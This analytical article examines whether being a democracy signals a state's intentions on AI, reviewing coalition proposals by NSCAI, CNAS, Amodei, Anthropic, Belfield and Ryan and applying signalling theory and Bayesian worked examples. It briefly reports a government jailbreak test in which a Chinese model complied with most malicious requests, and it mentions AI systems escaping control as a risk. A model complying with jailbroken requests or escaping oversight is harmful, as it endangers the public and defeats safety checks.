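# Regime Type as a Signal of a State's AI Intentions

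## Proposals for AI coalitions limited to democracies

Regime type is how a state chooses its rulers and what limits it sets on them. Since 2020, several American and British authors, a US government commission and the AI company Anthropic have proposed that states cooperate on advanced AI in groups limited, in name or in effect, to democracies. Members would share some mix of computer chips, research, intelligence and finished AI models, and would keep part of it from other states, especially China. The proposals rest on the inference that if a state is a democracy, others can trust it with advanced AI. Regime type thus serves as a visible sign of a government's intentions for the technology, which outsiders cannot see directly.

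How well regime type indicates a state's AI intentions depends on where one draws the line between democracies and other states, and on which intentions one wants to infer.

### Regime types and AI intentions

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg classifies the world's political systems every year, drawing on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts states into four classes as of the end of 2025. The 31 liberal democracies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, hold free and fair multiparty elections, and their courts and legislatures constrain the executive and protect civil liberties. The 56 electoral democracies, including Brazil, the United Kingdom and, since 2025, the United States, also hold free and fair elections but fall short on those constraints. The 57 electoral autocracies, including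 India and Russia, hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair. In the 35 closed autocracies, including China and Saudi Arabia, rulers face no multiparty elections.

Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. They give a range of 74 to 95 democracies because thirteen of the electoral democracies and eight of the electoral autocracies are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could put them on the other side. Kenya and Nigeria are just above the line, and Indonesia and Mexico are just below it. A coalition limited to the higher category, liberal democracies, would exclude the United States, where the leading AI companies are based.

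A government's AI intentions are harder to pin down, because the phrase covers at least five things:

- Pace of development: how fast a government wants its country's AI to advance. One that hurries through permits and power lines for data centres in order to overtake a rival has shown an intention about pace.
- Safety precautions: what a government will do to prevent accidents and misuse. It might make developers submit a new model to outside testers, and block the release if the model could help someone build a biological weapon.
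- Military use: what a government will let its armed forces do with AI, such as handing a swarm of attack drones over to software.
- Repression at home: whether a government will turn AI on its own population, as Chinese security agencies did when they used facial recognition to watch ethnic minorities in Xinjiang.
- Keeping agreements: whether a government does what it promised other states. Having agreed to report its largest training runs, it would report all of them, including those that nobody else would have found.

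A government can have some of the five intentions without the others. It might respect its citizens' rights but rush a dangerous model into service because it fears a rival, or test its models carefully and then use them to hunt dissidents. A prospective partner mostly wants to know about restraint, meaning a willingness to give up an available gain in AI speed or power to lower a risk. Evidence about one intention bears on another only if there is some reason the two go together, and the proposals vary a good deal in whether they give one.

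### Technology clubs of like-minded states

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress set up to advise it and the president, put a coalition of this kind into its final report in 2021. NSCAI's *Chapter 15* describes an Emerging Technology Coalition that would promote technology "according to democratic norms and values" and offer alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure. Its members would align their policies in seven areas:

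- technical standards and norms;
- joint research;
- the defence of democracy and human rights against censorship and illiberal surveillance;
- data-sharing;
- the promotion and protection of innovation;
- the training and exchange of talent;
- a programme of foreign aid for digital technology, which the commission called the International Digital Democracy Initiative.

The denial of technology to others falls under the protection of innovation, which includes export controls and the screening of foreign investment.

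The commission does not specify which regimes may join, referring only to "like-minded" nations and "allies and partners". According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the same report also called for formal agreements on AI in defence and intelligence with Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Vietnam. Vietnam is a closed autocracy, so for military purposes, at least, the commission seems to have given more weight to a state's position towards China than to whether it was a democracy.

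NSCAI uses regime type mainly to infer whether a state intends to use AI for repression. Its evidence is that Chinese companies have supplied surveillance and "smart city" systems to hundreds of cities abroad. The commission also saw this risk in democracies, citing democratic backsliding as a challenge in states whose governments may be tempted to use digital tools against liberal values. It neither expected nor wanted the United States, the coalition's leading member, to slow its AI development, and NSCAI's *Chapter 9* (2021) tells the US government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". The chapter also proposes a science and technology dialogue with China, the main rival, as part of a strategy that "mobilizes democratic allies and partners".

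A few months before the commission reported, Jared Cohen, then head of Google's Jigsaw unit, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had been much more specific about membership. *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Cohen and Fontaine, 2020) proposes a "T-12" with a founding membership of the United States, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. The T-12 would be an informal forum without a large secretariat or mutual defence pact. Members would begin by sharing information on supply chains and intellectual property theft, then agree on rules for technologies such as facial recognition and fund joint projects. Later, they would adopt joint export controls on chipmaking equipment and form a consortium to move chip production out of China. The group might grow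 to about twenty members within five years.

A year later, CNAS's *Unite technodemocracies* (2021) defined technodemocracies as countries with advanced technology sectors, advanced economies and "commitments to liberal democratic values". Two of the three conditions concern wealth and industry. A parallel CNAS plan (2020) put more weight on these, basing membership on large economies and broad technological capabilities. It proposed eleven core members, including the European Union as a single member. The table sorts the countries on these lists by their V-Dem class at the end of 2025.

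| V-Dem class | Cohen and Fontaine: founders | Cohen and Fontaine: later candidates | CNAS: core members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Australia, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden | Chile, Italy, Netherlands, Taiwan | Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea |
| Electoral democracy | Canada, Israel, United Kingdom, United States | Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa | Canada, United Kingdom, United States |
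| Electoral autocracy | India | none | none by name, though the EU includes Hungary |

The founding members Cohen and Fontaine propose include eleven of the world's 87 democracies and one state that V-Dem does not class as a democracy. They are selected mostly for their technological weight. At the launch of the CNAS plan, the former Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake contrasted her own idea, a coalition that would work out a democratic model for governing technology, with groupings that choose members for their technological capacity (CNAS, *Transcript from Common Code*, 2020). The two rules pick different states, and an outsider would learn different things about a state from its selection under each.

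Of the five intentions, Cohen and Fontaine most want to infer the last, keeping agreements, from regime type. They write that advanced democracies, unlike autocracies, have a long history of cooperating for common benefit, and the 2021 summary describes the prospective members as having "a deep track record of trust and collaboration". Much of their own article is evidence against this. Democracies split over whether to let the Chinese company Huawei build their 5G networks, even after Washington threatened to stop sharing intelligence with those that did. When Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, only the United States imposed penalties. Meanwhile, autocracies were working together on technical standards through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the International Telecommunication Union. Cohen and Fontaine present the T-12 as a way to repair this disunity, but if the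 club would have to create the record of cooperation, that record can hardly also be the reason to trust its members beforehand.

They also expect members to quarrel over the Israeli company NSO Group, which sold phone-surveillance tools to authoritarian governments. The case is awkward for anyone who infers attitudes to repression from regime type, since the seller was based in a democracy. They do not apply the inference to AI safety, where they want the T-12 to work with non-democracies, as on climate change, while taking care not to involve them too deeply.

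Others doubted the whole design. Just after the 2020 US election, Feldstein pointed out in *How Should Democracies Confront China’s Digital Rise?* that such a small coalition would leave out "swing states" like Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where the contest with China was taking place. He added that the European Union and the United States still disagreed about privacy, regulation and the use of data, even though both were democratic.

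### Amodei's coalition

The later proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a coalition of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its members would secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, delay their adversaries' access to the hardware needed for it, and offer the benefits to a growing number of countries that supported the coalition. The physicist Max Tegmark notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call this strategy the "entente".

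*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, contains a fuller version of the proposal. He expects that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive within a year or two and would then be the main source of any nation's military and economic power. He compares a state facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He therefore wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety rules, speed up the spread of AI's benefits, coordinate their economic policies, and defend one another with AI-directed drones and cyberdefences.

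Amodei proposes a coalition that would choose its first members by regime type and later ones by conduct. It would start with "ideologically aligned democracies", then take in countries that are less aligned "but prepared to meet the coalition's standards", and ideally, in the end, the whole world. He starts with democracies because he expects them to join readily, which is a claim about bargaining more than about how they will behave as members.

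When he does treat regime type as a sign of a state's intentions, the intention he has in mind is repression. He argues that powerful AI may make autocratic rule permanent, so democracies ought to hold the most power in the world or, failing that, there should be "strong protections" against the use of AI for repression. He concedes a lot with this second option, because a state of any regime type could in principle adopt such protections. He also makes them a condition of membership. Members would have to reject the AI-powered tyranny that Amodei had warned about five months earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and write safeguards into their own law.

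The safeguards he has in mind are a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing, court and legislative oversight of such weapons, an end to the state's bulk purchase of citizens' data, and a right to AI advice for anyone facing government action. He says the United States does not yet have them. Its agencies can buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he calls existing constitutional protections "not fully equipped" for the threat. If the coalition applied its condition on repression literally, the United States, its leading founder, would need new legislation before it could join.

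Amodei's evidence for trusting democracies in this respect is historical. He writes that modern democracies, with centuries of legal machinery behind them, have largely managed to balance the state's power against liberty, though he calls the balance uneasy. He offers no similar record for safety precautions. In discussing American policy, he largely complains that it is slow. Until 2026 he and Anthropic had pressed mainly for transparency, and the binding tests he now wants for frontier models are still a proposal. In his scheme, members would build good precautions together after joining the coalition.

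The coalition screens members for repression, but it also coordinates their work against biological, cyber and autonomy risks. A government that uses AI to persecute its citizens is therefore also excluded from joint work on preventing accidents, regardless of how careful it is with its laboratories.

### From repression to safety

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the regime under which frontier AI develops affects whether the technology is safe. Its paper *2028*, published in May 2026, compares two futures. In one, the United States and its allies lead China by 12 to 24 months in 2028; in the other, Chinese laboratories are nearly level. To reach the first, Anthropic wants to deny Chinese companies advanced chips, the equipment to make them, the use of American chips in foreign data centres, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers use to train their own (distillation).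 The paper describes the beneficiaries as "democracies", or as the United States and its allies, but does not list members.

Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules and norms for its use. Those rules will help to determine "whether the technology is safe, whose security it protects", and whose interests it serves. Authoritarian governments use AI to repress, and powerful AI would free them from depending on human enforcers, who can refuse orders or be too few. Anthropic concludes that democratically elected governments should bear the responsibility for these rules. As evidence, it cites surveillance in Xinjiang, censorship, state hacking, the export of repressive technology, and the Chinese army's use of commercial AI models to coordinate unmanned vehicles.

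All of this is strong evidence about repression and military use, but no separate evidence supports the word "safe". Inferring from surveillance in Xinjiang that a government would handle a frontier model carelessly requires a further premise, either that governments which restrain themselves towards their citizens are also careful with technical risk, or that repressive governments neglect it. That premise might be true, but a ruler obsessed with control might equally be quick to fear an AI system that could escape it. The Xinjiang record is not enough to determine which is right.

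Anthropic offers separate evidence on safety elsewhere in the paper. Of 13 leading Chinese AI laboratories, only 3 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so users can remove any safeguards.

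The gap between the Chinese and American companies is large, and a partner choosing between them would be right to care about it. But it is much weaker evidence about regime type, because it comes from only one autocracy and one democracy, and the companies differ in other ways. The Chinese ones trail the frontier and, as Anthropic stresses throughout, are short of computing power. The comparison also covers what developers did, while the inference is about what governments intend. The American companies' better record owed little to government, since federal authorities did not require the tests. Open release does not clearly separate the two systems either, since Meta, an American company, has published open-weight models, and Anthropic itself observes that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private. Anthropic competes with the laboratories whose access it wants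 to cut, so it would help to have someone with less at stake check its reading of their conduct.

The paper also describes a risk that does not depend on regime type. In a neck-and-neck race, Anthropic says, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before taking prudent precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. If so, the danger comes from how close the race is. A long lead would ease the pressure on whoever held it, but it would lower the risk only if the leader used some of that lead to be more cautious. Anthropic expects the lead to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. However, its three recommendations are to close loopholes in export controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI, and none of them commits a democratic government to setting those rules. Expecting a democracy with a comfortable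 lead to slow down is itself a prediction about its intentions.

### An alliance with a joint project

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a coalition with similar membership on a different basis. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. His template is the F-35 fighter programme, which Washington leads and allies help to fund. One motive is cost, since he estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

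He uses "allies" to mean "liberal democracies", and he names the United Kingdom, EU members of NATO, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. (V-Dem currently classes the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada as electoral democracies, and Hungary, a member of both the EU and NATO, as an electoral autocracy.) The partners would share the computing cluster and get access to the finished models over the internet or through licensed bodies that hold copies. The US government would make the main decisions and have first use. Adversaries, especially China, would not get the newest chips.

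Belfield compares three possible kinds of Western project on seven properties to judge which would be best. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a hostile race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a purely national project on security against theft, and last on feasibility. He bases the rankings on reasoning and historical analogy, and acknowledges that there is no consensus among researchers.

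Belfield invokes democratic accountability only when discussing legitimacy. His safety argument depends on the coalition's structure, in which several governments and companies must share evidence before a decision and any of them can complain or leave. He also argues that a clear joint lead reduces the temptation to cut corners. He is wary of a democracy acting alone, and cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its funding stayed secret from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice president, and there was no public debate on whether to use the weapon. He also worries that a government could use advanced AI to erode democracy at home. He therefore expects restraint to come from partners who can check one another, which raises the question of how much it depends on those partners being democracies.

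He excludes China because of espionage, theft of the models, and strategic rivalry, which have little to do with elections. The same paper also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import the most advanced chips if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Entry to this scheme would depend directly on safety precautions, so an autocracy with good regulation could qualify.

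### Risks that cross the coalition's border

Days after Amodei's June essay, Jordan Ryan sharply criticized these plans in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan accepts Amodei's account of the danger and his call for binding regulation, but argues that the international half of the plan does not fit the risks. A biological weapon designed with a frontier model, or an AI system that slipped out of control, would threaten people whether or not their country belonged to the coalition.

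Ryan draws two requirements from this, verification and legitimacy. Verification means checking that states do what they say, which needs, in his words, "visibility where the risks actually sit, not only where political trust already resides". Legitimacy means that those who must obey the rules have helped to write them. He notes that the nuclear age produced alliances, but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He would start a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI and give the most exposed countries a central part in setting standards. He would also draw on arms-control experience to design checks that work when trust is low, and give a body wider than any one coalition the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

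The need for verification is a basic problem for choosing coalition members by regime type. Even if regime type reliably identified the states that take precautions and keep agreements, the coalition would bring together the states that least need inspection and lose the ability to monitor the others. A more reliable signal would therefore leave more of the remaining danger outside the coalition.

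Ryan acknowledges that inspection among rivals has often failed, and he takes this as a reason to begin work on verification early. In 2001, for example, the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention and abandoned a decade of negotiation. This was also a case of a democracy declining to accept checks on itself.

The best reply to him is that a small group that already agrees on most things can start sooner and grow later. Amodei's coalition is meant to grow, ideally until it includes the whole world. Cohen and Fontaine cite a precedent. In 1973 the American treasury secretary George Shultz invited the finance ministers of France, Britain and West Germany to an informal talk in the White House library, and that meeting led to the G-5 and then the G-7. Belfield points out that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades to build. If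 Amodei is right that powerful AI is only a year or two away, a process that waits for universal agreement may well produce its first rules after powerful AI arrives.

This would be decisive if speed were the only consideration, but a coalition that expands from the most like-minded states outwards reaches China last. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing frontier AI. By the time it reached China, the coalition would have spent years denying the country chips and building AI-directed weapons against it. Belfield concedes that an adversary who could not win such a race would have to accept American dominance, seek an agreement or threaten escalation. Anthropic holds that talks on safety go best when the United States has a large lead, but it gives no example of a lead having that effect. The G-7 precedent offers little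 support either, because Russia joined but the group returned to seven members after 16 years.

Part of Ryan's demand can be met without opening the coalition's membership. Cohen and Fontaine would talk to non-democracies about AI safety from the outset. Belfield would let the allied project show adversaries edited results of its risk assessments, and perhaps admit inspectors, modeled on the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. But he puts agreements with adversaries in the fifth and last phase of his plan, and Ryan's argument is a reason to move them to the first.

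It is harder for a coalition to make its rules legitimate in countries outside it. By V-Dem's count, 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, and a coalition of democracies would write rules for them without their governments. Many democracies would be absent too. Ghana, Nepal and Jamaica hold free and fair elections but appear on none of the lists of founders, even though Ryan's concern about weak health systems and cyberdefences applies to much of the developing world, regardless of regime. Amodei offers such countries a share in the benefits and later membership, under standards that the first members will already have set.

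## How a membership rule can sort states by intention

States restrict membership in international bodies for several reasons, some unrelated to an applicant's intentions. But if a coalition of democracies treats elections as grounds for trust, its membership rule has to admit governments that will show restraint with AI and exclude those that will not. Both kinds of government have reason to promise restraint if the promise gets them chips.

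Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, offer a general theory of such rules. They assume that states design institutions deliberately, to further their own goals, and offer conjectures about how the problems states face affect membership, voting rules, central monitoring and other features. Two of the conjectures, M1 and M2, predict restricted membership for different reasons.

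### Two reasons for a small club

According to M1, membership gets more restrictive as the enforcement problem gets worse. An enforcement problem exists when an agreement would leave everyone better off but each party could do better still by cheating. The problem is worse in large groups. Koremenos and colleagues cite an argument by the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke about a treaty among three states, one of which may be unable to comply. Every time that state breaks the treaty, the other two must suspend their own cooperation to punish it, so they may do better without that state.

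None of this requires anyone to read intentions. Every state in the M1 story may want the same thing and face the same temptation, but a smaller group is easier to hold together. A few chipmaking countries could form a club on this basis whatever their regimes, as long as they can keep its benefits from outsiders. An alliance can do this by protecting only its members, but limits on ozone-destroying gases benefit everyone. AI cooperation produces both kinds of benefits. Members can withhold chips and access to models, but outsiders also benefit if members prevent an engineered pandemic.

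Under M2, membership gets more restrictive as states become less sure of one another's preferences. Koremenos and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty from uncertainty about what other states are doing and about how the world works. No membership rule will settle whether a certain training method produces a dangerous model, because that is uncertainty about the world. But a rule can help with uncertainty about preferences, such as whether a government would hold back a profitable model that looked dangerous, provided that it separates states that share the club's goals from states that want a free ride.

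A third conjecture, M3, supports larger groups when states quarrel over who gains more from a deal, because extra members weaken the zero-sum contest between any two of them and create more room for trade-offs. Frontier AI also raises this problem, since governments worry about falling behind as well as about accidents. The three conjectures can therefore have conflicting implications for the same coalition, and Koremenos and colleagues accept that the conjectures need not be consistent.

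M2 is also a conjecture about when states restrict membership, so it does not establish that the restriction picks the right states. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of “Rational Design”*, notes that the project sought to explain the form of institutions when other scholars were turning to their effects. He also criticises it for omitting interests as an explicit cause and for its limited treatment of power. Power matters for AI coalitions because powerful founders can write an entry condition that they already satisfy, or exempt themselves from one that they do not, so the condition gives information only about the states that have to meet it.

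### What joining has to cost

M2 works only if membership is what Koremenos and colleagues describe as a costly signal, an act too burdensome for a state with bad intentions to imitate. The World Trade Organization makes applicants bring important domestic economic rules into line with its own, and NATO asks for political and military reforms. A state that means to cooperate will accept these requirements, while one that means to break the rules will, ideally, find them too demanding. If entry is easy, both kinds join and membership doesn't reveal a state's intentions.

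The idea comes from the economics of education. In Eric Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Signalling*, employers cannot see whether a worker is able. A less able worker produces 2 units of output and an able one 5.5, and the two types are equally common. If nobody gets a degree, employers pay everyone the average, 3.75. If a degree revealed ability, employers would pay graduates 5.5 and everyone else 2, so a degree would raise a worker's pay by 3.5. Workers would then sort themselves if a degree cost an able worker less than 3.5 and a less able one more than 3.5, even if it taught them nothing useful.

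The same condition applies to a coalition. Let B be the value of membership to a state, c(r) the cost of the entry condition to a restrained state, and c(u) its cost to an unrestrained one. The condition sorts states by intention when

c(r) < B < c(u).

A flat membership fee cannot separate states that intend restraint from states that intend to race, because it costs both the same. A duty to delay the release of a model that fails a safety test might separate them. A restrained government would have delayed anyway and loses little, whereas a government intent on racing gives up the lead it wanted. Because this difference in losses comes from the intention itself, complying with the duty reveals something about a state's intention.

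The inequality also shows that a test can fail when the benefits of membership are too large. Suppose an unrestrained state would lose 8 units by giving up a race. It will stay out of a coalition that offers benefits worth 6, but will join one that offers chips and models worth 10, unless the members can make the condition more demanding or take back the benefits if it cheats. The proposed AI coalitions promise members large benefits, so a condition strict enough for an information-sharing forum could be far too weak for them.

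The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sorted states by intention imperfectly. Koremenos and colleagues treat refusal to sign it as a strong signal, and observe that states unwilling to accept its limits have generally stayed out rather than signing and then disobeying. But they also describe the treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology as a side payment to states that gave up the bomb, which made joining more attractive to honest and dishonest states alike. Iraq and North Korea both joined and pursued weapons anyway, so other states could infer more from a refusal to join than from membership.

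### NATO's enlargement and the states left outside

Andrew Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, applied M2 to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, three former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. NATO required candidates to meet standards on democratisation, civilian control of the military, and the settlement of border and ethnic disputes with their neighbours. In Kydd's account these criteria both identified the more cooperative candidates and encouraged cooperation among states that hoped to join. His game-theoretic model traces the process in steps:

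1. NATO chooses among three offers: no security guarantee, a guarantee only for candidates that cooperate, or a guarantee for candidates whether they cooperate or not.
2. The candidates decide whether to cooperate. Those committed to cooperation are willing to meet the criteria, and those less committed are not.
3. NATO extends the guarantee it promised. Since a guarantee is costly to give, NATO might prefer to collect the reforms and then break its word. Kydd assumes that the damage to its reputation would be large enough to stop it.
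4. States outside the alliance judge what its growth means for them. They are unsure of NATO's intentions, just as NATO was unsure of the candidates', and they may see the larger alliance as hostile.

The last step creates the dilemma in Kydd's title. The rule built trust among the states it admitted but broke trust with Russia. Kydd calls one equilibrium of the model (a set of strategies that no player wants to depart from) the "spiral", because enlargement is sometimes provocative in it. Whether expansion threatens or reassures outsiders depends partly on whether the offer is conditional. An unconditional guarantee would also protect a candidate that kept quarrelling with its neighbours.

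The alarm can arise without anyone having hostile aims, because what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, called this the security dilemma. Jack Snyder (2000) explains in his profile *Robert Jervis* that Jervis thought the dilemma was milder where defence is easier than attack and where others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Telling them apart would be hard with AI coalitions. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps its owner to repair its own systems and to break into other people's, and an outsider has little way of knowing which the owner intends.

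Kydd's evidence concerns military alliances, and among the five AI intentions it bears mostly on keeping agreements. Even the NATO case is still debated, and Chick Edmond (2026) writes in *Reimagining NATO Enlargement* that recent Russian aggression towards Ukraine has made the debate more urgent. People who think Moscow would have turned hostile anyway will give less weight to the alarm that enlargement caused. The mechanism is plausible either way, and it implies that states other than the applicants also draw conclusions from a membership rule.

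A rule based on regime type could alarm outsiders more than a rule based on conduct. An excluded government can accept inspections and remain in power, but its rulers may have to risk losing office to meet a demand for free elections. They may well conclude that the coalition opposes their rule and that no concession on AI would change that, which would give them a reason to accelerate their AI development.

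### Regime type as a trait

Whether regime type can serve as a costly signal depends on another of Jervis's ideas, his 1970 distinction between signals, which an actor can send easily, and indices, which it cannot easily fake. Snyder gives two reasons why an index is hard to fake: faking it may be too costly, or the index may be too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up. He equates Jervis's distinction with the one scholars now draw between cheap talk and costly signals. The term "costly signal" suits a state that gives something up in order to be believed. It suits regime type less well, because a political system is part of a state's make-up and no state became a democracy to prove that it would be careful with AI.

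Regime type therefore fails the cost condition. A democracy whose government intends to race already holds elections, so it can meet a democracies-only rule without changing anything. A restrained autocracy could meet the rule only if its rulers gave up their hold on power, perhaps the largest sacrifice any entry condition could require. So c(u) is zero for the first state and c(r) is enormous for the second, the reverse of what M2 requires. The rule sorts states by how hard it is for them to be democratic, which may differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

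Democracy can become a costly signal when a club requires it and a government reforms in order to join. Kydd interprets NATO's criteria roughly this way. He also reports an objection from the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argued that the countries NATO admitted were solid democracies with civilian control of their armies before enlargement became a possibility. If Reiter is right, the democratic criteria demanded little of the successful candidates and revealed little that NATO did not already know. Kydd does not fully accept this, and replies that his model requires only that policymakers believed enlargement would promote democracy. That reply defends his explanation of why NATO set the criteria, but does not show that NATO learned anything about the candidates from them.

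Hungary also shows that an assessment made when a state joins can become outdated. Kydd cites research on the benefits of enlargement for Hungarian democracy, but the country is now an electoral autocracy.

A trait that correlates with an intention is evidence of it, even if having the trait requires no sacrifice. Doctors use a patient's age in this way to assess the risk of heart disease. Regime type has advantages as evidence of this kind because outsiders can observe it easily, experts already measure it every year, and a government cannot change it overnight to win a shipment of chips. But an inference from regime type rests entirely on the correlation, whereas a good entry condition gives the applicant a reason to reveal what it intends.

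Relying on regime type can also stop better evidence from appearing. In one equilibrium of Rasmusen's education game, employers would regard a worker with a degree as no more likely to have high ability than anyone else. Workers gain nothing from studying, so none of them do. An autocracy might likewise be willing to admit inspectors to its data centres, but the offer would not help it join a coalition that counts only elections. The coalition would then see that autocracies do not volunteer for inspection, partly because of its own rule.

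### How far a trait should move a judgement

Bayes's rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in odds. The odds that a state is restrained are the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

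The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears among restrained states than among unrestrained ones. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

A hypothetical example shows what this means for a coalition. Suppose that 60% of V-Dem's 87 democracies and 40% of its 92 autocracies are restrained. Nobody has measured the actual percentages, but most people would call this a large difference.

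A democracies-only rule then admits 52 restrained states and 35 unrestrained ones (false admissions), and it shuts out 37 restrained autocracies (false exclusions). Democracies make up 59% of the 89 restrained states and 39% of the 90 unrestrained ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. An observer who started at even odds and then learned that a state was a democracy should raise the probability of restraint from 0.50 to 0.60.

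Suppose the coalition had a test of conduct that 90% of restrained states and 10% of unrestrained states would pass. The test's likelihood ratio would be 9, so a pass would raise the probability that a state is restrained from 0.50 to 0.90. Applied to all 179 states, the test would admit 80 restrained states and 9 unrestrained ones, and would exclude 9 restrained states. Both kinds of error would be about three quarters less common than under the democracies-only rule.

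These pass rates are also invented, and they probably overstate how well the test would work. A real test would have to satisfy the cost condition, and unrestrained governments would study it for weaknesses. Even a test half as strong would be a better signal than regime type, since a likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.82.

### How sure a coalition needs to be

Whether 0.60 is enough depends on what the two errors cost. Let G be the coalition's gain from admitting a sound member and L its loss from a false admission, and let p be the probability that the applicant is restrained. Admitting it yields pG − (1 − p)L on average. Turning it away yields nothing. Admission is worthwhile when the first quantity is above zero, which rearranges to

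p > L/(L + G).

If a false admission does four times as much harm as a sound member does good, then L = 4, G = 1 and the threshold is 0.8. A democracy is well below the threshold, at 0.60, if the coalition knows nothing else about it, while a state that has passed the test is above it, at 0.90.

The table applies these values to every state in the example. The last column adds 1 for each restrained member and subtracts 4 for each unrestrained one, before rounding.

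| Rule | Restrained states admitted | Unrestrained states admitted | Restrained states shut out | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit every state | 89 | 90 | 0 | −271 |
| Admit all democracies | 52 | 35 | 37 | −87 |
| Admit democracies that pass the test | 47 | 3 | 42 | +33 |
| Admit any state that passes the test | 80 | 9 | 9 | +44 |

With these inputs, a democracies-only coalition scores below zero, which is the score for having no coalition. Requiring members to be democracies as well as pass the test also lowers the total, from 44 to 33. An autocracy starts with odds of restraint of 0.67. Passing the test multiplies those odds by 9, to 6, which is a probability of 0.86. That is above the threshold and well above the probability for an untested democracy.

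This last result assumes that the test works equally well everywhere, and it may not. Inspectors can usually learn more in a country with a free press and independent courts than in one where officials control what visitors see. If 20% of unrestrained autocracies could pass by cheating, a pass by an autocracy would have a likelihood ratio of only 4.5 and would raise the probability of restraint only to 0.75. The coalition should then reject that state but still admit a democracy with the same result. Openness to inspection may be a better reason to favour democracies than any difference in how much restraint they intend.

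Kydd's dilemma also changes the threshold. If admitting a state alarms outsiders and so causes the coalition an extra loss of 0.5, the threshold rises to (L + 0.5)/(L + G), or 0.9. If rejecting an applicant instead drives it to speed up its own programme, causing the coalition a loss of 1, the threshold for that applicant falls to (L − 1)/(L + G), or 0.6. A coalition that ignores these reactions will too readily admit states whose membership frightens a rival and reject states that could do damage from outside.

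### When regime type would be enough

The judgement depends heavily on the prior probability. The next table shows how each kind of evidence changes different priors, with likelihood ratios of 1.5 for being a democracy and 9 for passing the test.

| Probability of restraint beforehand | After learning that the state is a democracy | After learning that it passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
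| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.8, weak evidence decides a case only when the applicant is already close to it. If a coalition already has good reason to trust a state, such as decades of shared intelligence, the fact that the state is a democracy can bring it over the threshold. In practice, much of the trust among likely founders may come from such records but be credited to regime type. For a state that starts at 0.2, even the test leaves too much doubt.

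Regime type would be more useful to the coalition if it correlated more strongly with restraint. With L = 4 and G = 1, the coalition should admit democracies without testing them if at least 80% are restrained, and should exclude untested autocracies if fewer than 80% of those are. It could look for a group that meets this threshold by using a stricter definition of democracy. If 85% of the 31 liberal democracies were restrained, they would qualify as a class, though that class would leave out the United States. The other 56 democracies would then need a rate of only 46% to keep the overall figure at 60%.

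Regime type at 0.60 is also sufficient when the stakes are lower, with L less than one and a half times G. This could be true of a forum for comparing technical standards, where an unreliable member wastes some meetings and leaks a few documents. It probably wouldn't be true of a coalition that gives its members the trained parameters of a frontier model, since nobody can take those back. A coalition could therefore admit states to low-risk work on weak evidence and ask for much more before it shares anything dangerous.

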